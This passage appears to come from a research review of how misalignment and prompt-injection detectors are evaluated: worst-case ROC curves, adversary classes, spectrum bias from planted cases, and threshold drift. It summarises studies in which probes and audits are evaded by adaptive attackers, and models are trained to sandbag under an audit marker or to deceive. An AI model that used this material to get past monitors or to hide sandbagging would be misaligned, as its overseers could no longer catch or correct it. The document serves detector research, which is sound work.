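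A claim of 95% recall allows for one miss in 20, so a single miss doesn't refute it. The attack has to succeed more often than that. If a tester optimises 20 cases and five evade the detector, the claim is doubtful, because a detector that caught 95% of such cases would miss five or more out of 20 only about 0.3% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also checked their successful attacks by hand, because an attack can fool an automatic judge as well as the defence.

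Failed attacks, by contrast, are weak evidence of robustness even in large numbers. Willison (2026) wrote of prompt injection that 6,000 failed attempts give "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent and all of one kind, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence. But that bound applies only to more attempts of the same kind, and a serious attacker would bring a new method.

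*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) points out that we can observe a system being broken but never observe that it is secure, because an attack may still come. The drawback is that no observation can refute the claim that a precaution is necessary, so new attacks can add to the list of precautions but nothing removes one. Herley mentions using a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't refute the rule that passwords must be longer.

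The claim that only adaptive curves count is also hard to refute. Even if a detector validated only on a static test worked for years, a proponent could answer that an attacker able to beat it had not yet appeared. Many defences never tested against adaptive attacks have failed once someone tried to break them, but this doesn't prove that every detector needs such a test. The test may not be worth the effort for a detector that nobody has a reason to beat.

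### Audits of weights and activations

By 2026, the demand for a stated threat model had also extended to audits of a model's weights and activations. A company might use the same audit on a model downloaded from a supplier who had full control of its weights, or on a model it trained itself using data from a customer who never touches the weights. The audit could work well in the second case and be worthless in the first, so a report that it is "robust" means little until the auditor says who can change the model and when. Access between calibrating the audit and running it matters most, because anyone who can alter the weights in that time can change what the audit measures.

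*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes an audit to detect whether someone has removed a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The audit's weight signal stayed high through six ordinary fine-tuning runs, but a model trained against the audit passed it while still giving unsafe answers to all 20 held-out harmful prompts. The audit also needs a genuine copy of the original model for comparison. An auditor who knows these limits can still use it, for instance to screen models whose makers had no reason to hide anything.

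Some audits already state what their adversary can do. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a check on whether a hosting company is really running the model it advertises. The adversary knows the probes, the threshold and the scoring rule, but in the main test it cannot optimise directly against the score. A supplementary test allows limited optimisation against the score, and retraining the whole model is out of scope. Readers can at least judge whether these limits fit the company in question.

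Detectors for hijacked AI agents, whose instructions an attacker has replaced, have been tested less against adaptive attackers. Only one of the works covered by *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) evaluated an adaptive attacker, and the paper itself didn't test one.

### An adversary without limits

One objection is that an adversary without limits can beat any detector, for example by editing the detector, so testing against one can't help anyone choose between detectors.

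Carlini and colleagues accept the premise and conclude that the tester must restrict the adversary. Cryptographers do the same when they define security against every attacker with limited computing power. Results against a restricted adversary do distinguish one system from another. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with safeguards switched on. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that benchmark attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who tailored the attempts to either model might do better, but a tenfold difference is still useful to a buyer.

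Agreeing on which limits are reasonable is harder. Carlini and colleagues would restrict what the adversary knows and can change, but not how long the search runs, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000. Nasr and colleagues likewise give the attacker plenty of computing power, and would not call a defence secure if a day of computing on a cluster of processors could break it. They say they were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to break.

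An operator may well want to know how a detector performs against attackers with limited skill, time or attempts. A detector that takes a skilled team a week to beat will stop most people who misuse a chatbot, even though it fails the test that Nasr and colleagues set. If attackers lose their accounts after about 15 attempts and can't practise elsewhere first, the success rate within 15 attempts is a sensible measure.

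## The case that every curve belongs to a stated adversary

On the third view, "the adaptive curve" has no meaning unless its adversary is stated. Suppose two teams test the same probe against attackers who know about it, both with the threshold at a 1% FPR. One team reports 60% recall and the other 20%. Both can be right, since the first team may have given its attacker ten attempts and the second ten thousand. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly holds that attack success rates mean something only under a defined threat model, and that rates from different threat models are not directly comparable.

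### The worst-case curve

Against each adversary A in a class, a detector has some recall at the threshold whose FPR is a. The worst-case curve takes the lowest of these:

worst-case recall(a) = min over all A in the class of recall(a, A)

Adding an adversary to the class can lower the minimum but can't raise it. The static curve is the worst-case curve of a class with one adversary, who sends the planted cases unchanged.

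The worst-case curve need not be the curve of any single attacker. Take two attackers, X and Y, with these results:

| | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker X | 20% | 90% |
| Attacker Y | 50% | 55% |
| Worst-case curve | 20% | 55% |

X lowers the scores of most cases to just below the stricter threshold, so a slightly looser threshold catches them again. Y hides nearly half the cases thoroughly and has little effect on the rest. An operator who had tested only against X would expect to gain 70 points of recall by accepting a 5% FPR, but the gain against the class containing both attackers is 35 points.

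An attacker must know the operator's threshold to force the worst case at either setting. If the attacker guesses wrong and plays X against the 5% threshold, recall is 90%. The description of the adversary class therefore includes whether the attacker knows the threshold.

If the class also includes an attacker who can pick the better of X and Y for each case, recall could be anywhere from 0% to 20% at 1% FPR and from 45% to 55% at 5% FPR, depending on how much the successes of X and Y overlap. The two curves aren't enough to narrow these ranges, so a tester needs the results for each case.

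Statisticians have studied worst cases of this kind since the 1960s. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) reviews this work, most of which is about designing the best detector when the true distributions are known only to lie within certain sets. The simplest solution applies when one pair of distributions, one benign and one bad, is the hardest to tell apart at every threshold. Some sets contain no such pair, just as no one attacker in the table is the hardest to detect at both 1% and 5%.

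In one classic model, an adversary can replace a fraction ε of the cases with anything at all. For a fixed detector, the worst replacements score below every threshold the operator might use, so

worst-case recall(a) = (1 − ε) · static recall(a).

If ε is 10% and static recall is 95%, worst-case recall is 85.5%. Here the same adversary is the worst at every threshold, and the whole worst-case curve can be calculated from the static one. Few adversary classes allow this, so researchers have to run attacks to estimate the worst case.

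Each attack a tester runs within the limits of the class sets an upper bound on the worst-case curve. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between this bound and the true worst case the defence's "obscurity" to that attacker. One image classifier's defence kept 75% accuracy against the attack in its original evaluation and 0% against a stronger one, so its obscurity to the first attack was 75 points. They found hardly any obscurity in another defence, which had 47% accuracy to begin with. Testers usually cannot compute the true worst case, so they can show that obscurity is large but seldom that it is small.

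Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the lowest upper bound they can find on an image classifier's worst-case performance. They run a pool of attacks, keep the most successful result for each image, and call the outcome the attack frontier. Giving the attacks more computation can only bring the frontier closer to the true worst case, but nobody knows how large the remaining gap is.

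Sampling error can make the lowest measured recall too low. Suppose five attackers would each leave a recall of 60%, and a tester tries each on 40 separate cases. The lowest of the five results will average about 51%, because the tester has picked the sample in which chance reduced recall the most. Testing the apparently strongest attacker again on new cases removes this bias.

### What the class has to specify

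For a misalignment detector, it helps to list the number of attempts separately from the adversary's other powers, and to state the adversary's aim as the behaviour that must survive. Each column in the table permits everything in the column to its left.

| | Narrow | Wider | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the detector | Doesn't know it exists | Knows the design | Has the trained weights and the threshold |
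| What the adversary can change | Inputs | Inputs and training data | Inputs, training data and the model's weights |
| Number of attempts | One | A few before a ban | Unlimited, on a private copy |
| Behaviour that must survive | The same harm at full quality | The same harm at lower quality | None |

According to *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), research often treats an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as simply present or absent. Many attackers fall in between. For example, a customer of a chatbot company may have read about probes without having seen the company's own, and may get a few refusals before losing the account.

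Three settings in each of four rows make 81 classes, and nobody will measure 81 curves for each detector. But a result for one class often bounds the results for others. If an attacker with one attempt and no knowledge of the detector lowers recall to 60%, worst-case recall is at most 60% for every class that includes this attacker. Guarantees carry over from stronger adversaries to weaker ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to an adversary with full knowledge implies robustness to one who knows less, but not the reverse.

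Some classes of adversary don't contain each other, so adversaries can't always be ranked by strength. For example, one adversary may have the detector's weights but only a single attempt, while another has thousands of attempts but no weights. The first does more damage to some detectors, and the second does more to others.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) claims robustness only against attackers who cannot query the deployed detector. Its monitor relies on a secret key, and attacks optimised against one key worked less well against detectors with other keys. Because the paper states which attackers it covers, readers can check whether the claim applies to a particular service.

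### How much the gap varies

A ROC curve needs a stated class of adversary because, in the evidence on probes, the loss of recall varies widely with the adversary and the detector. Bailey and colleagues found that some probe designs hold up better than others and that evading the monitor lowered the model's performance on a complex task. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found in *RL-Obfuscation* that the loss of recall depended on how the probe pooled its scores over tokens and on the threshold used in training. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a probe on one model caught every attack from two adaptive adversaries and 65% of those from a third, while the corresponding probe on another model caught none.

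So the adaptive gap depends on both the detector and the adversary, and even the ranking of two detectors can change with the adversary. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) tested detectors of manipulated images against attacks with four different objectives, each a different measure of how far the image had misled the classifier. The table compares two of the detectors on a standard set of small photographs. The activation-based detector learns from examples of manipulated images, while the prediction-based one needs only clean images. Each figure is the FPR at which the detector catches 95% of the manipulated images, averaged over several limits on how much the attack could change an image, so lower is better.

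| Attacker's objective | Activation-based detector | Prediction-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (the usual choice) | 82.1% | 25.1% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 82.9% | 24.9% |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 83.7% | 24.6% |
| Gini impurity | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| All four | 95.4% | 64.8% |

None of these rates would be acceptable in use. The prediction-based detector is much better against three of the objectives but worse against Gini impurity. Anyone who tested only with the usual objective would have chosen that detector without learning about this weakness.

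Carlini and colleagues do not find statements like "A beats B against X, but B beats A against Y" useful. They would fix one threat model and compare the detectors on the best attack for each case. The last row does roughly this, counting a picture as caught only if the detector catches every version that fools the classifier, and the prediction-based detector does better there. That ranking is right for an operator whose adversaries can use all four objectives. It could change for a different class of adversaries, and the two worst-case curves might also cross, so that one detector is better at a 1% FPR and the other at 5%.

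Scionis and colleagues found rankings equally unstable when they changed the strength of the adversary rather than its objective. Researchers usually score an image classifier's robustness at a single maximum size of change that the adversary can make to the image. When the team changed that maximum from the benchmark's usual value, 17 defences in one comparison moved at least five places in the ranking. In another comparison, all ten moved at least two places.

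Their remedy is an index that adds up each defence's shortfall from the best known result across all sizes of change. This gives a stable ranking, but it shares a drawback with AUROC. An operator who expects small changes gets a score that depends partly on large ones. Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting the full curve of robustness against the size of the change, which keeps the information that a single index loses. For a probe, the equivalent would be a plot of worst-case recall at a fixed FPR against the number of attempts.

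### When evasion ruins the behaviour

An adversary that has to preserve a behaviour can fail by destroying it, for instance by garbling a request. A detector that gives the ruined case a low score hasn't missed anything, and a high score may be a false alarm. Granese and colleagues therefore discard manipulated pictures that no longer fool the classifier, and Gupta and Jenner don't count evasion as a success if the model's outputs have become poor.

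If the detector still flags the ruined case, that does not show that it resisted the attack. The optimiser failed both to evade the detector and to preserve the behaviour, and a poor optimiser would do the same against a weak detector. Hiding this behaviour may be incompatible with carrying it out, but to support that conclusion, a tester would need to show that the same optimiser can preserve the behaviour when the detector is absent and can evade a detector already known to be weak.

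Planted cases can have the same problem before any optimisation. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) tested detectors for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Eight of the planted models misbehaved under the prompt used to validate them but not under the prompt the detectors used. Scores on those eight models therefore don't measure how well the detectors catch an active attack.

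Counting ruined cases also distorts recall. Suppose a tester optimises 100 bad cases. The behaviour survives in 60 of them, and the detector catches 45 of those. The behaviour is gone from the other 40, and the detector flags 2 of those. Counting all 100 gives a recall of 47%, which is wrong because 40 of the cases are no longer bad. Recall on the 60 successful rewrites is 75%.

A sensible attacker could send the originals instead of the 40 ruined versions. A detector with 95% static recall would catch 38 of those originals, so recall over all 100 cases would be (45 + 38) / 100, or 83%. Leaving out the 40 exaggerates the damage in this example, because optimisation worked on only some of the cases. It also breaks the rule that a larger class of attackers can't have a higher worst-case curve, because each attacker is then measured on a different set of cases.

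This explains why the prediction-based detector in the MEAD table seems to do slightly better against all four objectives combined (64.8%) than against Gini impurity alone (67.6%), where lower is better. Granese and colleagues trace such results to the discarded pictures. If a Gini attack on a picture fails to fool the classifier, the Gini test excludes that picture. The combined test includes it if another attack succeeds on it, and many of the pictures added this way are easy to catch.

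Evasion may also damage the behaviour without destroying it, as in the complex task that Bailey and colleagues studied. Whether this damage protects anyone depends on its size. Suppose evasion lowers recall from 95% to 40% and halves the output's usefulness. If harm is proportional to usefulness, the expected harm per attempt rises from 5% of the full amount to 60% × ½, or 30%. Evading the detector would stop being worthwhile only if the output kept less than about 8% of its usefulness. Less damage may be enough to deter an attacker who needs a working program, because half a program may be useless. The definition of the adversary class therefore has to include how much of the behaviour must survive.

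### Drawing the class too narrowly

The weakness of the third view is that a designer can state the adversary and still make a useless claim. For example, the designer could define the class of adversaries as people who send the planted cases unchanged, and the static curve would then be the correct worst-case curve for that class. An operator who read "95% in the worst case" and overlooked the definition would make the same mistake as someone who trusted the static curve.

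A detector's measured performance depends on which attackers it is tested against. MEAD combines many attacks and takes the worst result for each image, but its attackers don't know which detector they face. Its worst case therefore doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the detector, and Granese and colleagues leave fully informed attackers to future work. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, a simple text audit had an AUROC of 0.978 against a fixed attack and 0.560 once the attacker had adapted. Someone who tested only the fixed attack could have truthfully reported 0.978.

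A larger class of adversaries isn't always better. Fauß and colleagues warn that a set of distributions that is too small gives no robustness, while one that is too large makes the worst case so pessimistic that a detector designed for it works poorly under ordinary conditions. If the benign and bad sets overlap, no detector can reliably separate them, and they do overlap when the class lets the adversary drop the bad behaviour altogether.

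The designer should choose the class of adversaries before the test and justify the choice on grounds independent of the test, including evidence about which adversaries exist. A designer who can redefine the class afterwards can exclude every attack that succeeded, and no experiment could then refute the claim. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking of any evaluation whether it would have found cases that evade the detector if they existed. A designer who has tried only one kind of attack will often have to answer no, however carefully the report describes that attack.

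The class of attackers can also widen when the detector goes into use. A claim limited to attackers who can't query the detector may be true in the laboratory. But if a service refuses every request its detector flags, its users may be able to learn from the refusals what it flags, and the claim no longer covers them.

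## Do planted cases overstate a detector before anyone adapts?

A detector's recall in use can be lower than its static curve shows, for two reasons. Planted cases may be easier to detect than natural ones (misbehaviour that nobody created on purpose), and natural cases may change in response to the detector. If recall drops from 95% in the laboratory to 60% in use, either reason could explain the whole drop. Better test cases would correct the first problem, but the second requires a more robust detector or tighter limits on who can query it.

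### Clear-cut cases make a test look better

Medical researchers now call the first error spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests that were introduced with optimism later proved worthless. One reason was that the studies had covered too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which can make a test look more accurate than it is.

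Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how this effect arises in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and a test errs mostly on people near the line between having the disease and not having it. A pregnancy test would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, because few people at the clinic are in the first days of pregnancy. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has 97% recall and a 3% FPR when researchers compare hospital patients who have infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, recall is 72% and the FPR is 8%. If one patient in ten has an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the first set of figures and 50% on the second.

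The two-bell-curve model behaves the same way, even with no one adapting to the detector. With planted cases centred at 4, recall at a 1% FPR was 95%. If natural cases are milder and centre on 3, recall at the same threshold is 75%, and if they centre on 2, it is 37%. If the benign cases seen in use centre on 1 rather than 0, the FPR at that threshold rises from 1% to 9%.

Researchers who train a model to misbehave choose how pronounced the misbehaviour is, and they have a reason to make it pronounced, since faint misbehaviour is hard to verify. A study of police work offers a close parallel. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reviews an experiment in which researchers gave people known doses of drugs and examiners tried to spot who was under the influence. For every drug tested at different doses, the examiners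 were less accurate at the lower one, yet the researchers highlighted results at three and six times the usual prescribed dose.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 accuracy studies. In that review, studies that recruited patients and healthy people separately overestimated performance threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population. Such reviews usually compare odds ratios, which are the odds of flagging a bad case divided by the odds of flagging a benign one. On that scale, a threefold correction would reduce recall from 95% to about 86% at a 1% FPR.

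The bias doesn't always appear, though. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pooled studies of software that looks for dying bone in the hip. Studies that used healthy people as controls had 89% recall and a 7% FPR. Those that used people with other diseases, supposedly the harder test, did better, with 95% recall and a 4% FPR. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, dropping four studies with separately recruited controls made no material difference, although recall in the remaining five could still be anywhere between 59% and 92%. Subtracting a standard amount from every curve based on planted cases would therefore be wrong.

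### What a sandbagging probe had learned to detect

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* found that a text audit failed once the attacker adapted, but it also tested probes that nobody was trying to evade. The team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to get school maths problems wrong whenever the prompt contained a marker announcing an external audit. In the model used for the main probe test, the marker cut accuracy from 50.5% to 2.0%.

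The probe had learned to tell an earlier sandbagging model from the original Qwen. On three fresh samples of 200 questions, it separated the new sandbagging model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. But fine-tuning also distinguished every sandbagging example from the benign ones. When the team ran the probe on two harmless fine-tuned models, it flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of their examples. The probe had learned to detect fine-tuning, so an operator who used it would have flagged almost every customised model as sandbagging.

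The team then tried several controls, each of which removes a different innocent explanation for a high score.

| Control | What it shares with the sandbagging model | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the same prompts, with every answer correct | Fine-tuning and training questions | The probe detects fine-tuning, or these questions |
| Fine-tuned on another harmless mix | Fine-tuning | The probe knows only one harmless recipe |
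| Fine-tuned to change its answer format when the marker appears | Fine-tuning and a reaction to the marker | The probe detects any reaction to the marker |
| Sandbagging and harmless models from a new training run | The same recipes | The probe detects accidents of one run |

The team trained a new probe to separate the sandbagging model from the harmless model that had been given the same prompts. Within that training run, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 and an FPR of at most 1.5%. On the other harmless mix, which was not used to train the probe, the AUROC was still 1.000 but the FPR was 25.5%. The probe ranked the two groups perfectly, but its threshold was wrong for the new mix.

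The same probe had AUROCs of 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489 on three pairs of models from other training runs. At 0.128, the harmless model scored higher than the sandbagging one in about 87% of comparisons. Whatever the probe used to tell the first pair of models apart was close to useless on the third new pair and misleading on the other two.

Training on several runs helped a little. The team had defined success in advance as an AUROC of at least 0.9 and an FPR of at most 10% in at least four of five held-out runs. They trained each probe on four runs and tested it on the fifth. The probes met both thresholds in one run when the harmless training examples came from one recipe, and in two runs when they came from all three. When the team left the format-changing recipe out of training, the probes met both thresholds in one run, and the FPR reached 89.5%.

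The perfect AUROC within one run is weaker evidence than it might seem from the 200 questions, because all the answers came from one pair of models. The sample size is therefore one for the claim that the probe recognises sandbagging models. Five runs is also a small sample. Even if the runs were independent, one pass in five would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

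One of the five models also failed to sandbag, since the marker lowered its accuracy by only 4 points. Holding it out therefore doesn't test whether the probe detects sandbagging, and in the other four tests the probe was trained on examples from this model that were wrongly labelled as sandbagging. This may explain some of the failures, but it can't explain the three poor AUROCs on new pairs, because all three of those models did sandbag.

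These results come from one small model and one kind of task, and a different probe might do better. But they give a way to check the high static scores from other planted models. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe compared prompts given to the same model, so fine-tuning alone can't explain its 99.3% AUROC, but a reaction to the trigger might. The matching control would be a model that does something harmless, such as changing its answer format, when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

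### Traces of the planting itself

Fine-tuning is easy to detect partly because researchers plant behaviour with narrow training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models with planted behaviour, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad advice, some played a word-guessing game, and one expressed a love of cats.

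The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text unrelated to the planted behaviour, and averaged the difference between their activations at the first five tokens. When they translated this average difference into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the training data. Adding the difference back into the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its training data, even in reply to unrelated requests.

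The team gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With up to five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the models. An agent without the clues managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no such clues.

This matters for ROC curves because misbehaviour that emerged during broad training might leave no such trace either. A probe trained on narrowly planted models could depend on a signal that natural cases lack. Minder and colleagues didn't test misalignment detectors, so we can't tell from their work how often this happens. But if it does happen, we would expect errors like those of the sandbagging probe, which flagged harmless models.

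They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cake, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards cake. In support of this, cancelling the average difference made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It also made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text, while the result for the third was unclear.

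### Which cases count as deception

Spectrum bias is a sampling problem, and a doctor can often establish the diagnosis by other means. With AI, it may be unclear whether a case involves deception at all. Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something, but they argue that many planted cases may not contain it.

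The behaviour in some planted cases may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger could be more like the opossum. Researchers would have to vary what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes to find out. Smith and colleagues think that some models trained to hide an ability behind a password are probably acting by reflex, and the sandbagging models use a similar trigger.

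In some planted cases, the model may be writing fiction. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model guards secret documents beneath the White House and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but wrote it like a scene from a novel, describing its own rigid posture. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They acknowledge that the question itself may have raised this suspicion.

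A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, Gemini continued to say so under ordinary questioning. Smith and colleagues think that Gemini probably believed it, in which case it wasn't lying. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the characters in MASK, but didn't make it drop the Qwen identity.

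This doesn't settle whether the curve is too high or too low. A probe might catch role-play easily and miss real deception, in which case a test built from role-play would overstate its performance. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector could also catch every strategic lie but miss reflexive responses, and a test built from those responses would then understate how well it detects strategic lies.

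Wrong labels among the benign cases can also make a detector look worse than it is. In another MASK scenario, a church has a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff know about it. The model admitted that they did but invented reassuring details, including a pest-control company. MASK labelled the answer honest because the model told the truth about the one fact it checked.

Labelling errors can greatly reduce measured recall at a low FPR. Suppose that 2% of the cases labelled honest are really lies, and that a detector ranks every lie above every honest answer. To get the measured FPR down to 1%, the tester must raise the threshold until it excludes half of the mislabelled lies. If these score like the correctly labelled lies, the detector will miss about half of those too. Its measured recall is then about 50%, even though it ranks the cases perfectly and its measured AUROC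 is still 0.99.

Researchers can avoid some of these doubts by labelling a case deceptive only if the model states its intention to deceive in its written reasoning. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for present models. But this method counts all unstated deception as benign, and a test that uses it can't show whether a detector finds deception or only confessions that people can read, which a text monitor could find without access to activations.

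One result suggests the difference is large. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* reports that Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2025) found that a sandbagging probe's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.57 on planted models that never state their intent in text. In the two-bell-curve model with equal spreads, this would reduce recall at a 1% FPR from about 45% to 2%. Both sets of models were planted and neither had adapted to the probe, so the drop comes from the choice of planted cases alone.

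### How far better controls have repaired the tests

People who rely on planted cases can argue that these are ordinary faults of experimental design, which researchers can fix by adding harmless fine-tuned models, checking that the planted behaviour is active, varying its strength and holding out whole training runs. The evidence so far doesn't rule this out, and some of these fixes have worked. Adding a matched harmless model removed most of the sandbagging probe's false alarms within a single training run, though adding more varied harmless models did little to reduce them in new runs.

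Minder and colleagues also reduced the traces of narrow training by mixing ordinary web text into the 40,000 documents they used to plant false facts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents reduced the traces substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer identify the broad topic on average. The models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably one small Llama model. The team recommends mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the planted behaviour, but can't be sure that no other artefacts remain. They didn't test whether a detector trained on the models with weaker traces would work better on natural cases.

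Smith and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require labelling individual lies. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful. The detector could score well by learning, for example, that a certain role in the game usually lies, so it would have to work in related games too. Current models may also be poor at lying unless they can write out their reasoning, and an opponent that could read that reasoning wouldn't need a detector.

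Each control rules out a known explanation, but none can show that a planted behaviour resembles the natural one inside the model. Researchers need natural cases to show that. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about looking for them in complex tasks where an agent's actions can contradict its words. They add that current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings, and suggest that researchers could instead specify which observable misbehaviour a detector should catch. Claims about the detector would then be narrower, but researchers could test them.

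### Splitting the loss

A tester who has some natural cases can separate the two errors by measuring recall four times at the same threshold. The benign cases used to set the threshold should resemble those the detector will be used on, including harmless fine-tuned models if the operator expects any. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Not optimised | Optimised against the detector | Adaptive gap |
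|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Natural cases | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Loss from planted to natural | 15 points | 25 points | |

An operator who reads a 95% detection rate off the static curve will catch 35% of natural cases that have adapted. Of the 60 percentage points lost, 15 would be lost even on natural cases that made no effort to evade the detector. Adaptation accounts for the other 45.

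Someone who tested only planted cases would see recall fall from 95% to 60% under optimisation, an adaptive gap of 35 points. They would then expect 60% recall in use, which is 25 points too high. Measuring natural cases without optimisation helps, but it doesn't show what recall on natural cases would be with optimisation. If the two losses simply added up, that recall would be 95 − 15 − 35, or 45%. It is 35% here because optimisation lowers recall by 10 points more on natural cases than on planted ones.

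The adaptive gap could also look reassuringly small because the detector was already missing most natural cases. If it caught only 20% of them before adaptation, adaptation could lower its detection rate by at most 20 percentage points.

Measuring these differences takes more natural cases than researchers usually have. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had 37 unscripted deceptive runs. With that many cases and a recall of 80%, the margin of error is about 13 points, so a 15-point loss from planted to natural cases would be barely detectable. Estimating the extra 10 points of damage to within 10 points would take about 260 independent cases in each of the four cells.

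## When recall falls at a fixed threshold, is the separation lost too?

The adaptive gap is measured at a constant FPR, but an operator usually keeps the threshold constant, so the FPR changes if benign scores move. If recall at a fixed threshold falls from 95% to 9%, the detector may no longer be able to tell bad cases from benign ones, or it may still separate them as well as before, with all the scores shifted. The operator misses the same cases either way, but the second problem is much easier to fix.

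### Two changes that look the same at the old threshold

We can return to the two-bell-curve model, with its threshold of 2.33 for a 1% FPR, and compare two cases. In the first, bad scores drop by 3 and benign scores stay the same. In the second, all scores drop by 3.

| | Before | Only bad scores drop | All scores drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of benign scores | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Centre of bad scores | 4 | 1 | 1 |
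| Recall at the old threshold | 95% | 9% | 9% |
| FPR at the old threshold | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 20 million |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.76 | 0.998 |
| FPR needed for 95% recall | 1% | 75% | 1% |

Lowering the threshold to −0.67 brings recall back to 95% after either change. At that threshold, the detector flags three quarters of benign cases after the first change and 1% after the second, the same as before. The adaptive gap at a 1% FPR is 86 points for the first change and zero for the second.

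In practice, recall can fall both because the threshold is out of date and because the separation has shrunk. If bad scores drop by 3 and benign scores by 1.5, recall at the old threshold is again 9%, but resetting the threshold to a 1% FPR raises it to 57%. Of the 86 points lost, 48 came from the outdated threshold and 38 from the reduced separation.

Whether a fall in recall means lost separation depends partly on which scores the adversary can change. An outside attacker who rewords a request doesn't affect other people's requests, so benign scores stay the same and any fall in recall is lost separation. Someone who retrains the model can shift the scores of both benign and misaligned cases, so recall can fall even if the two groups remain equally well separated.

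The repairable fault, a drop in all scores, is also easier to notice. With a million benign requests a day, the original detector raises about 10,000 false alarms. If all scores drop by 3, it raises about one every 20 days, and someone will probably ask why the alarms have stopped. If only the scores for bad cases drop, the 10,000 daily false alarms continue.

### Ordinary updates can cause the same faults

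Scores can move without an adversary. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold for a 1% FPR and then replaced the model beneath it with a later public version. In 10 of 18 comparisons the FPR at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison. In the two-bell-curve model, the FPR rises that much when benign scores rise by 1.3 standard deviations, and if bad scores rise by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change.

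Re-setting the threshold on stored benign prompts, which needed no new labels, brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the nine comparisons of the first phase. Shire and Kim also built a check that estimates the current FPR from benign scores alone. Across all the layers they tested in the first phase, the check flagged 92% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged 2% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved.

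A check on benign scores can't detect a change that affects only the scores of harmful prompts. When Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the update, detection of one of three targeted kinds of harm fell in three of five runs, and neither the benign check nor the AUROC rule detected the drop. A check on labelled harmful prompts did, but the team added it after seeing the results. The stored prompts used to re-set the threshold also have to be trustworthy. When an adversary supplied 1% of them, the new threshold flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

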